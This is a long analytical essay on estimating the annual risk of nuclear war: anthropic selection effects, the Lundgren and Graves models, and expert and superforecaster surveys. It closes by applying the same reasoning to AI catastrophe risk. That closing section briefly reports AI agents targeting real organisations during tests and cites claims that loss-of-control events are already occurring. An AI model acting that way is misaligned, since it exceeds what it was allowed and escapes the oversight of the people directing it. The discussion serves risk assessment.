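Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such Earths, 500 would have an eruption, and everyone would die on 450 of them. Of the 550 Earths that still had people, only 50 would have an eruption in their past. Survivors relying on that record would put the chance of an eruption at one in eleven, when the true chance was one in two, or 5.5 times as high. As the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero, the factor by which survivors underestimate the risk grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain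 to wipe out humanity.

The argument depends on the catastrophe removing the people who would have recorded it. If everyone survives, Q and η are both 1 and there is no bias. At the other extreme, a collapse of the quantum vacuum, which some physicists feared a particle accelerator might set off, would destroy the whole planet. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that accelerators were safe because the Earth had survived more violent natural collisions for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject this reasoning because nobody could have observed any other outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already raised the same objection in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*

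Evidence from outside the Earth's history can sometimes avoid this problem. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star from the stars near the Sun. But we have no other planet with nuclear-armed states to study. Ćirković and colleagues count global nuclear war among the risks to humanity's existence, but they say it is generally difficult to learn about man-made hazards from the statistics of deep history. Other writers have applied their argument to the Cold War.

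### How many people a nuclear war would leave

Most of the nuclear wars considered here would not kill everyone. A war that stopped after a few detonations would leave nearly everyone alive to record it. According to *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, even a full-scale war between the superpowers would have left many survivors, although it would have killed billions. Scouras warns that the death toll is very uncertain, because nuclear winter (cooling caused by smoke from burning cities) might kill more people than blast, radiation and fallout.

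A war with survivors can still bias the record. *Nuclear fine tuning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the argument to any past threat that would have left a much smaller population. The size of the effect depends on how many people would be alive today. Imagine many copies of the world, all with the same annual risk. Let c be the ordinary chance of a clean record, (1 − p)⁸¹, and let s be the population today of a world that has had a nuclear war, as a share of the population of one that has not. Of all the people alive today in these worlds, the share who look back on a clean record is

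c / (c + s(1 − c)).

The table's last column gives the annual risk at which that share falls to 5 per cent. That risk is the upper bound after accounting for the bias.

| Population after a war, compared with no war | Clean record at 0.1% a year | Clean record at 1% a year | Clean record at 10% a year | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 44% | 0.02% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 93% | 47% | 0.02% | 3.8% |
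| 50% | 96% | 61% | 0.04% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 99% | 89% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99% | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | None |

The first row shows the figures with no bias, which are the same as the earlier ones. A war that cut the population by a tenth would barely change them. A commenter on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, another online essay, makes the same point about catastrophes of that size and notes that the Second World War killed only about 2 per cent of humanity.

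The bias is large in the lower rows, but even there a high risk is hard to reconcile with the record. If the annual risk were 10 per cent and a war killed all but a tenth of the population, 99.8 per cent of the people alive today would be living in the aftermath of a nuclear war. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* credits a similar point to Michael Vassar, who says that if nuclear wars were common and survivable, we should expect to find traces of past wars.

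The right value of s is uncertain. A war in 1962 would have left more than sixty years for the population to recover, which would bring s closer to 1. But a commenter on the essay *Nuclear war anthropics* argues that only people who think about such questions should count, and guesses that a war that killed a billion people would leave a tenth as many of them, because it would destroy universities and survivors would be occupied with staying alive. That would make s 10 per cent even though most of humanity survived. Accepting this guess would raise the upper bound from 3.6 to 6.3 per cent, which is still well below 10 per cent.

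### Why survival may still be evidence

The argument so far accepts that observation selection weakens the record. Several critics deny even that, including for a war that would kill everyone.

Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, asks whether it is true or false that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. He says it is true, though five of the seven people he asked at or around a conference got it wrong. He thinks they confused two probabilities. Given that people are here to discuss the Cold War, the probability that humanity survived it is 1, however dangerous it was. But the question was how probable it is that the Cold War was safe, given that humanity survived. By Bayes's theorem, that is

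P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) / P(survival).

Survival is more probable if the Cold War was safe, so learning that we survived must raise the probability that it was safe. Armstrong later withdrew the rest of his essay, which proposed a general theory of such reasoning, but this inference doesn't depend on that theory.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the most detailed reply. In one example, ten people who eat a Mediterranean diet have all reached 100. Their survival is good evidence that the diet is healthy if a researcher picked them at random when they were young, but little evidence if he went looking for centenarians. People who distrust the nuclear record assume that humanity is like the second case, but Thomas thinks this assumption needs an argument.

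His main argument uses two people. Jack lives on an Earth where each generation faces some chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption may kill everyone. Jill lives on Mars, which has no such danger, and studies the Earth's history. She can treat a long period without a fatal eruption as evidence that the risk is low, since she would have been there to see one. Jack knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another. So they should reach the same estimate. It doesn't matter that Jack could not have seen the Earth destroyed, because what he should believe depends on the evidence he has.

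The Martian also helps with a puzzle from the discussion of *Nuclear war anthropics*. One commenter claims that a family tied to a shop in Washington, a likely target, should learn less from the absence of nuclear war than a family in New Zealand. He thinks the Washington family should even discount what the New Zealanders tell them, as they might discount a drug company's account of its own product. But the two families have read the same history and are estimating the same risk, so they have no obvious reason to disagree after comparing notes.

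Thomas also explains why it is wrong to use the factor of 5.5 as a correction. Suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations, each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, and he is deciding between eruption rates of one in two and one in eleven per generation. The absence of a fatal eruption favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Once he has taken that into account, finding as many as one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. Together, the evidence favours one in eleven by about 72 to 1, so the frequency he observes is a good guide. Multiplying it by 5.5 uses the second piece of evidence but ignores the first. Thomas compares this to a doctor interpreting a test without considering how common the disease is.

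### Two ways to reason about one's own existence

The reply relies on an assumption that some philosophers reject. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), Thomas holds that people should normally match their confidence to the known chances. He applies this principle even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, which he expects to be controversial. The alternatives start from a rule for how to treat the fact that one exists.

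Under the self-sampling assumption, you weight each possible history by its probability, then reason as if you were a random person within it. Under the self-indication assumption, you also give more weight to histories with more people, because they contain more people you might have been.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies both rules to the Cold War. In its example, a cold war has either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, with both cases equally likely at first. A billion people live before the cold war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. The probability of the dangerous case starts at 50 per cent under self-sampling and at 43.6 per cent under self-indication, which gives that case less weight because dangerous worlds tend to have fewer people. Someone who then learns that they live after a cold war ends up at 1.1 per cent under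 either rule, because the remaining histories all have the same population and survival is 90 times as likely in the safer case.

Self-sampling gives this answer only if the people who lived before the cold war count among those you might have been. A commenter on *How good is humanity at coordination?* shows what happens if only people alive in the current year count. He compares two equally likely hypotheses about how well humans handle nuclear weapons:

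| | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Less competent | 10% | 20% | 70% |

He also assumes that there are many worlds, so that some people are alive now under either hypothesis. Under self-indication, finding that everyone survived raises the probability of competence from 50 to 87.5 per cent. Under self-sampling among people alive now, it rises only to about 52 per cent, because nearly everyone alive now would find that their world had escaped under either hypothesis. The earlier table of populations uses this second method.

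The anthropic shadow therefore depends on two assumptions besides a deadly war. The first is that other histories are real, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If there is only one history and a war would leave anyone alive, someone will be there to record either outcome, so the bias disappears. The second is that people who died before the present don't count as observers. Nobody in these discussions gives a convincing reason to exclude them, and the commenter distrusts self-sampling itself because the choice of whom to include is arbitrary.

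### Whether near misses escape the bias

The list of near misses is subject to observation selection, even though a near miss leaves its witnesses alive. If an incident had escalated and killed everyone, nobody would be here to list it, so the list can contain only incidents that stopped before that point.

This selection affects the frequency of near misses less than one might expect. Steward counts three crises in eighty-one years, or 3.7 per cent a year. If each had a one in three chance of killing everyone, someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would raise that frequency to about 5.5 per cent. If the chance was one in a hundred, the frequency would hardly change. The selection matters more for the escalation probability, because any list made by survivors will contain only near misses that did not end in extinction.

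*Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a 2021 conversation in which the writer Julia Galef raised this problem with the philosopher Toby Ord. She would have given many near misses about a 25 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, but realised that surviving them all would then have taken a surprising amount of luck. With ten such events, the chance of avoiding war would be under 6 per cent. Ord answered that very high totals suggest something is wrong with the individual estimates. The essay asks why neither of them considered observation selection, which could make each estimate seem reasonable even though the total was too high.

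One reply is that worlds with ten very dangerous near misses seldom have survivors, so most survivors should find either a short list of near misses or a long list of fairly harmless ones. A long list is therefore a reason to think that the average near miss was less dangerous than it looked, even though only survivors can make lists. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that this selection effect doesn't seem to have distorted the historical record much, though he cautions that few papers have studied it.

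A second model in Ćirković and colleagues' paper supports this reply. Like the rule of succession, it initially treats every value of the probability that a disaster kills everyone as equally likely, so surviving three crises still gives an escalation probability of 20 per cent. Ćirković and colleagues explain that if disasters are common, they can't be extremely severe. They therefore count survival as evidence in this model, which is hard to reconcile with the warning they draw from their simpler formula.

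### The effect on the eighty-one years

If Thomas is right, the earlier estimates from the clean record need no correction, even for a war that would kill everyone.

If the shadow argument is right, the record contains no information about wars that would leave nobody alive. Someone who began with Laplace's prior could not use the record to lower its implausible starting risk of 50 per cent a year. They would need a different prior, based on evidence such as how often crises begin and how leaders behave in them.

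The two sides differ much less about the use of a single weapon, because nearly everyone would survive to record it. For a full-scale war, the size of their disagreement depends on how many people would be left. If a war left a tenth of the population, the shadow would reduce the ratio by which the record favours an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent from about 2 to 1 down to 1.1 to 1, leaving almost nothing of evidence that was already weak. The evidence against a risk of 10 per cent would remain strong, since the record would still favour 1 per cent over 10 per cent by about 450 to 1. A risk of 10 per cent would fall within the upper bound only if a war left less than about one in 270 of the people who would otherwise be alive today.

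## Published estimates, expert forecasts and what the numbers are worth

Published estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war range from about 0.02 per cent to more than 2 per cent, partly because they measure different events. Hellman's 2008 figure covers only full-scale wars that grow out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and Barrett and colleagues' estimate covers only wars started by false alarms between the United States and Russia. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, adds up the probabilities of three ways in which the Cold War could have turned nuclear. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, estimates the chance of a nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter.

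Other figures come from surveys. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, report the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, which they ran for the Forecasting Research Institute. They also collect earlier results: a 1997 survey by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Senator Lugar's survey, a poll by the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), and a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity.

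In the table, the constant-rate model turns forecasts for longer periods into annual probabilities. The broadest events come first.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Method | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | Any attack with a nuclear explosion, including terrorism | Next 10 years | 79 experts | 2.2% |
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | Next 50 years | 11 experts | 0.7% |
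| Lundgren, 2013 | Nuclear war from crises and mishaps | Cold War, 44 years | Bayesian model | 1.3% |
| Lundgren, 2013 | The same, plus conventional wars that turn nuclear | Cold War, 44 years | Bayesian model | 2.1% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Nuclear war | Before 2022 | Nearest power of ten | 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US–Russian war by false alarm | Data from 1975 to 2012 | Fault tree | 0.9% median, 2% mean |
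| Graves, 2019 | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Next 40 years | Two incidents and a prior | 0.3% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | To 2045 | 110 experts; 41 superforecasters | 0.24%; 0.05% |
| PS21, 2015 | More deaths than the Second World War | Next 25 years | 50 experts | 0.2% |
| Tournament, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity dies | To 2100 | 12 experts; 88 superforecasters | 0.11%; 0.05% |
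| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis | Count over about 50 years | Crises and participants' odds | 0.02–0.5% |

The surveys asking forecasters about very deadly wars all give a risk of less than 0.3 per cent a year, while most of the models give around 1 or 2 per cent. Differences in the events they cover explain only part of this gap. The models mostly cover war between the superpowers, which would probably kill more than ten million people, so their estimates do conflict with the forecasts.

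### Lundgren's three paths

Lundgren considers three paths to nuclear war: a crisis that escalates, a mishap mistaken for an attack, and a conventional war between great powers. On each path, a trigger event has to happen and then lead to nuclear war. He gives each trigger's probability a beta distribution, usually starting from the Jeffreys prior and adding imaginary observations where he thinks something is already known. He then updates the distribution on the historical record.

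For crises, Lundgren averages the middle of Kennedy's range, 41.7 per cent, with Bundy's 1 per cent to get 21.3 per cent. He assumes that nuclear war would have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, with an even chance of turning nuclear. This implies a 42.7 per cent chance of the provocation. Because no such provocation occurred, he lowers the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis from 21.3 to 11.5 per cent. He treats all the other Cold War crises together as equivalent to a second Cuban crisis that also ended without nuclear war, and gets 14.3 per cent for the two. That is about 0.35 per cent a year, close to the result of Hellman's method when Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates are weighted equally.

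The mishaps contribute much more. Lundgren starts from a list of twenty by Alan Phillips, a radiologist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and doubles it to allow for Soviet secrecy. He then weights each mishap by how easily somebody could have mistaken it for an attack. A mishap counts as one unit if it happened during a crisis and half a unit if it happened in a calm period. A false warning of missiles counts as five units, because leaders would have fifteen minutes or less to check it. The total is 100 units.

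His prior gives each unit a 10 per cent chance of a mistake, as if half a mistake had occurred in five trials. He counts one real mistake in the 100 units, so the estimate becomes

(0.5 + 1) / (5 + 100) = 1.4 per cent.

Lundgren also sets the chance that a mistake would lead to war at 10 per cent for ordinary mishaps in calm periods, 30 per cent for those in crises, and between 13 and 76 per cent for false warnings of missiles. Together these numbers give a 34.9 per cent chance of nuclear war by mishap during the Cold War.

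The one mistake is Petrov's alarm, although Petrov correctly judged the warning to be false. Lundgren counts it because he thinks Soviet procedures required Petrov to report the alarm as real, and only his departure from them prevented that report. Someone who thinks officers like Petrov were there to catch false warnings would count it as a success. When Lundgren removes the incident, the chance of war by mishap falls from 34.9 to 14.6 per cent. The total for crises and mishaps would fall from 44.3 to about 27 per cent, or from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent a year. Nearly half of the annual figure therefore depends on treating Petrov's decision as luck.

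Most other doubts about the list matter far less. Removing Able Archer, which Lundgren counts as three false warnings, lowers the estimate only from 34.9 to 33.2 per cent. Doubling the number of mishaps of every kind would raise it by less than one percentage point, because each harmless mishap also lowers the estimated chance of a mistake.

Lundgren then asks what the risk would have been if the crises had come at other times. By his dating, the pressure to launch on warning grew from about 1976, three years after the last crisis of the Cold War. He puts the chance of nuclear war in a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 14.1 per cent for 1962 and 36.9 per cent for the later period. Allowing for such a crisis raises his estimate of the risk from mishaps to 44.1 per cent.

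The last path starts from the political scientist Jack Levy's list of nine general wars among the great powers between 1495 and 1945. Lundgren assumes that, without nuclear weapons, another such war would have begun in 2.5 per cent of peaceful years, and uses the decades since 1945 to estimate how many of these wars deterrence prevented. If 65 per cent of the remaining wars turned nuclear, this path adds a 19 per cent chance of nuclear war. Together, the three paths give a 60.9 per cent chance, or 2.1 per cent a year.

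That figure is easy to misread as a current risk. Lundgren assigns all the risk of a general war to the Cold War and none to the years after 1989. Graves quotes the same result as 1.4 per cent a year, which is the annual risk that compounds to 60.9 per cent over all sixty-six years from 1945.

Many of the inputs are guesses. Lundgren, for example, first assumed an 80 per cent chance that the November 1979 warning would have led to war if nobody had dismissed it. He tested his 44.3 per cent total for crises and mishaps by halving or doubling seven inputs at once. The total fell to 7.3 per cent when every change lowered the risk and rose to 91.2 per cent when every change raised it, a range of about 0.2 to 5.4 per cent a year. The seven inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the range shows how little the data restrict the answer.

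### Graves's two incidents

Graves counts only two incidents, the Cuban crisis of 1962 and Petrov's alarm of 1983, which gives one completed interval of 21 years. When he wrote in 2019, another 36 years had passed without a comparable incident. Statisticians call this second interval censored because it had not yet ended.

Let τ be the average time between incidents, under a constant rate. The likelihood multiplies the probability density of a gap of exactly 21 years by the chance of a gap longer than 36 years:

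L = (1/τ)e^(−21/τ) × e^(−36/τ) = e^(−57/τ)/τ.

This is largest when τ is 57 years. Counting one incident in the 57 years after 1962 gives the same answer, because the Cuban missile crisis marks the start of the period and isn't counted. If Graves had started in 1945, he would have had two incidents in 74 years, or one every 37 years. Updating his original count to 2026 lengthens the open interval since the last incident to 43 years and the average to 64.

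The result is very sensitive to Petrov's alarm. Without it, there would be no incident after Cuba, the likelihood would keep rising as τ grew, and the best estimate of the rate would be zero. Graves's estimate therefore depends even more than Lundgren's on counting the alarm as a serious near miss. Graves treats it as equal to the Cuban crisis, although several people above Petrov would also have had to believe the warning for war to follow.

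For the escalation probability, Graves uses a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 10, which has an average of 8/18, or 44 per cent, and an 80 per cent range of 30 to 60 per cent. He calls these numbers conservative and cites Kennedy's odds, along with Castro's statement that the nuclear weapons in Cuba would have been used against an American invasion. The prior is equivalent to having observed eighteen such incidents, eight of which ended in nuclear war, so adding the two survivals would lower the average only to 40 per cent. Laplace's uniform prior would give 25 per cent after the same two survivals, and someone who trusted Bundy would use 1 per cent.

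Multiplying the rate by the average escalation probability gives

1/57 × 8/18 = 0.78 per cent a year,

or about 27 per cent over forty years. Graves reports 11 per cent over forty years, which is only 0.3 per cent a year. He refers readers to a software package for the details, and the paper does not explain the difference. With Bundy's 1 per cent, the annual risk would be under 0.02 per cent, so the escalation probability affects the result far more than whether incidents come every 37, 57 or 64 years.

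### Experts and superforecasters

Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts, 41 superforecasters and a sample of the American public for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among the public. The superforecasters were people who had excelled in forecasting tournaments or had since shown equal skill. They and the experts spent a median of nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their answers.

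The respondents thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but spread the risk fairly evenly across conflicts between China and the United States, on the Korean peninsula, between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran. A model of only the United States and Russia would leave out much of that risk. The sample included very few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

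The older surveys are weaker. Tetlock's survey had eleven experts, whose median estimate for nuclear use within fifty years was 29 per cent. Twenty-three interested laypeople gave 30 per cent. The 2022 tournament had only twelve nuclear and other domain experts. Williams and colleagues give two figures for PS21, 5 per cent over twenty-five years and 6.8 per cent by 2030, which imply annual risks of about 0.2 and 0.45 per cent.

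The Lugar survey is the most quoted but has a serious problem. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, points out that the answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent. The report on the survey highlighted the mean of 29 per cent but not the standard deviation of about 26 points. An odd cluster of answers also fell between 50 and 59 per cent. Nobody recorded the respondents' reasoning, so we cannot tell whether those people had an argument for their answer or meant that they did not know.

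Forecasts for short periods are harder still to compare with annual estimates. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that a person in London would be killed by a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion. This is the risk to one person in one city, so it should be lower than the risk of nuclear use anywhere. The same month Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who had worked with Baum and Barrett on their model of nuclear war, gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear use would kill at least one person by 1 July. No such death occurred, but that tells us little about whether he was right, because an event with a 4 per cent chance usually doesn't happen.

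These estimates are not all independent. Lundgren took Kennedy's and Bundy's odds from Hellman's 2008 article, Graves also relied on Kennedy, and Barrett and colleagues used Hellman's rate of crises. Respondents with low estimates in the 2024 survey often cited the long success of deterrence, which is the same record of non-use that other estimates rely on. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar announcement, reports a risk by 2045 of 5 per cent according to experts and 1 per cent according to superforecasters, and almost certainly refers to the 2024 survey rather than a second one.

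Forecasters can add information about the present that a count of past years leaves out. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars. The superforecasters do have a record of accuracy on other questions, but these typically covered one to three years, according to Graves.

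### Podvig's objection

In autumn 2022 commentators put the chance that the war in Ukraine would turn nuclear at 10 to 25 per cent. Pavel Podvig, who doubts that the Norwegian rocket alarm reached Yeltsin's briefcase, argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, and that turning such a frequency into a probability is meaningless.

Seth Baum answered that this objection applies to frequentist methods, which infer the probability of an event from how often similar events have happened. Bayesian methods start from a judgement and revise it as evidence arrives, so they can be used for an event that has never happened.

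Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary that describes the exchange, agrees with both men about frequencies but accepts only part of Baum's answer. It argues that Bayesian reasoning can help people revise their own opinions, but that there is no way to choose between the opinions of different people, such as Kennedy and Bundy. Experience does not settle such disagreements either. As the economist Alain Enthoven once told an Air Force general, "General, I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

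This goes too far, because the evidence rules out some opinions, such as a constant risk of 10 per cent a year. Others are inconsistent, such as thinking a full-scale nuclear war more likely than the first use of a nuclear weapon. But decades without nuclear use do little to distinguish a risk of 0.1 per cent a year from one of 1 per cent, and Brookings is right that people with the same evidence can keep disagreeing within that range.

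Brookings makes a better argument about forecasts during the war in Ukraine. Russian leaders make threats in public because threats give them bargaining power, while efforts to calm things down often happen in private. An observer who raises their estimate after every threat and never sees the private efforts will overestimate the risk. This bias mainly affects forecasts for the next few weeks or months and matters less for an average over decades.

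### Twenty orders of magnitude

The strongest evidence for Podvig's side comes from people who wanted forecasting to work. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops on North Korea, Russia and China for thirty-six experts and skilled forecasters. Each participant read four imaginary crises set in 2029, all beginning with twenty-five deaths, and estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate from one threshold to the next. The six thresholds were the opening incident, 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use and a nuclear attack on an American state.

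For one of the China crises, the estimates for the last threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the average wait for an all-out nuclear war would be eleven seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps accounts for part of this. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance gets one in 100,000 for the whole chain, while someone who gives each 1 per cent gets one in ten billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step therefore becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. The accident chains in Hellman's model and in the fault tree have the same weakness, although the clean record limits how high their totals can go.

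Carnegie attributes the spread to real disagreement about how wars escalate, not to faulty forecasting. The participants did disagree about which route to all-out war was most likely. On average, each gave one route a 70 to 75 per cent chance, but for every crisis the group had between five and eight different favourites. Some of the spread probably does come from the method, though. Carnegie admits that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and it gave them no fixed period and did not let them compare estimates. Some of the extreme answers may just mean "practically impossible".

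Scouras reached a similar view from older estimates, which differ widely and mostly rest on intuition or simple analysis. Subjective estimates tend to settle at 1 or 50 per cent, which suggests to him that intuition is too coarse for this question. More careful analyses of nuclear terrorism still disagreed, with Matthew Bunn estimating a 29 per cent chance over a decade and John Mueller less than one in a million per attempt. Scouras thinks researchers should either improve the methods or make a proper case that the problem is intractable.

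After Hellman's proposal, Congress ordered a study, which the National Academies published as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The study committee was not asked to estimate the risk. It found little direct evidence for an empirical estimate and called the policy relevance of an overall figure "unclear". But it said that experts' judgements are often the only information available, and it recommended risk analysis for narrower questions, such as which of several options would reduce a danger most.

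### Refusing to give a number

Graves reports that someone accused him of rank speculation and said, "I am not willing to speculate." He answered that refusing to speculate in practice means treating the probability as negligible, which he considers unrealistic speculation too.

Brookings gives no probability but still recommends that governments make nuclear use less rewarding for Russia. However, any choice about how much to spend, or how much danger to accept, implies some range for the risk. A government that rejects a cheap safeguard as not worth the money is acting as if the risk were very low, even if nobody has written down a figure.

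Officials also use such numbers. Carnegie cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 American intelligence estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. This fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

Brookings prefers relative statements, such as "more than yesterday". But verbal estimates can be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rated its chance of success at 30 per cent and told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

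The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has set since 1947, is a relative measure of danger with no defined scale. Scouras points out that nobody has said whether ten minutes to midnight means half the danger of five. The Cuban crisis came during a period when the clock showed the danger falling. Its safest setting, seventeen minutes to midnight, dates from 1991, the year plotters took Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase.

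### Decisions that need only a rough figure

The National Academies list order-of-magnitude estimates among the usable methods. To make one, an analyst sets extreme limits on the probability and then narrows them. Whether the resulting range is precise enough depends on the decision it informs.

Williams and colleagues' survey contains the figures for a test. Their experts thought that $500 million of funding would raise the chance of a secure crisis communications network among nuclear-armed states from 15 to 25 per cent, and that the network would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a quarter. Multiplying these by their 5 per cent forecast gives

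0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.125 per cent

off the chance of a catastrophe by 2045. With ten million deaths, the minimum for a catastrophe in the survey, that is an average of 12,500 lives, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters expected the funding to raise the chance of a network from 10 to 18 per cent, the network to cut the risk by 15 per cent, and the risk to be 1 per cent. Their figures give 1,200 lives, at about $420,000 each.

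The experts' and superforecasters' figures differ by a factor of ten, but both are far below the $10 million or more that American agencies usually assign to preventing one death. The funding would look like a bad use of money only if the risk were less than a twentieth of the superforecasters' estimate. Combining medians in this way is crude, and Scouras objects to multiplying probability by deaths at all, because it treats a rare enormous war like a common small attack. Even so, a government could decide on the funding without knowing which group is right.

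Lundgren also uses his estimate to ask whether the world was better off with nuclear weapons. He calculates that they prevented an expected 1.26 or so conventional world wars and caused an expected 0.61 nuclear wars, a ratio of roughly two to one. On those figures, nuclear weapons left the world worse off if a nuclear war would be more than about twice as destructive as a conventional world war, and he thinks it could easily be five or fifty times as destructive. That conclusion could hold even if his risk estimate were moderately wrong. It depends more on his assumption that deterrence explains the whole decline in general wars since 1945, which Mueller disputes because he thinks the great powers would have avoided another one anyway.

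Some choices need only a comparison between options. The National Academies say that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones, and easier to explain. In Carnegie's workshops, participants who disagreed wildly about the probability of war still gave fairly consistent rankings of which steps in an escalation would be most valuable to prevent. They ranked the late steps highest, after nuclear use had begun, but few participants could suggest a practical way to prevent those. Carnegie therefore recommends more work on keeping states from putting their nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis. Such alerts also ranked fairly high, and they have happened often enough to study.

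A rough estimate is of little use when an action has large benefits but might also raise the risk modestly. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said that fear of Russian nuclear use had been one reason for withholding long-range weapons from Ukraine, even if the probability rose only "from 5 to 15 per cent". An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is too imprecise to detect a change of that size.

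## AI near misses and the absence of an AI catastrophe

Analysts still cannot tell from eighty-one years of history whether the annual risk of nuclear war is nearer to 0.1 or 1 per cent. The record for artificial intelligence is far shorter. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the technology into general use, on 30 November 2022. There has been no AI catastrophe in the four years since, but there have been alarming incidents. In July and August 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had targeted real organisations during tests. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out long tasks on its own.

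Several writers have compared the situation with the Cold War. The journalist Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, suggests the name "Bay of Bots" crisis for the race between the United States and China, and says that many people see a parallel with October 1962. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* starts with Petrov, who said his superiors "were lucky it was me on shift that night", and asks what would happen if an AI system had to make such a judgement. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy imagining doomsday scenarios to notice a real one between two nuclear powers.

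These parallels are about rivalry and human judgement. Whether the nuclear methods can also estimate AI risk depends first on which event the estimate covers.

### Which catastrophe

Here an AI catastrophe means an event in which AI systems that nobody is directing kill at least ten million people or take lasting control of a major state. The ten-million threshold matches the one in Williams and colleagues' survey of nuclear experts. The definition excludes attacks by people who use AI as a weapon. It also excludes cases where a leader launches missiles because an AI system wrongly reports an attack, since that would be an inadvertent nuclear war.

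Under a looser definition, the record might already contain an event. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. At the newspaper's conference in November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. If one of the four years since ChatGPT's release contained such an event, Laplace's general rule gives a probability of loss of control of (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33 per cent a year, compared with 1/6, or 17 per cent, for a catastrophe, which has not occurred in those years.

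### What four years can show

The Jeffreys estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent a year, and the 95 per cent upper bound, calculated the same way as for the nuclear record, is 53 per cent. Neither figure is a useful forecast, because a four-year record is too short to outweigh the prior.

| Annual probability | Chance of 4 clean years | Chance of 81 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | Practically none |
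| 10% | 66% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 96% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 92% |

The AI record favours an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 10 per cent by only 1.5 to 1. If the annual risk is constant, the upper bound on it would not fall to 10 per cent until 2051.

The starting date also matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, where starting in 1960 instead of 1945 raises the upper bound on the annual risk by less than one percentage point. ChatGPT in 2022 could answer questions but could not spend days breaking into computer networks, so someone worried about agents might start the count much later. If the count began in July 2025, the upper bound would be about 88 per cent a year.

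Anyone who says AI must be safe because nothing terrible has happened yet is relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand, as is anyone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent a year.

### Counting uses instead of years

People use AI systems an enormous number of times a year, so one could measure risk per use, much as airlines measure safety per flight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026, and none had ended in catastrophe. Dividing three by the number of runs gives an upper bound of about one catastrophe in 47,000 runs.

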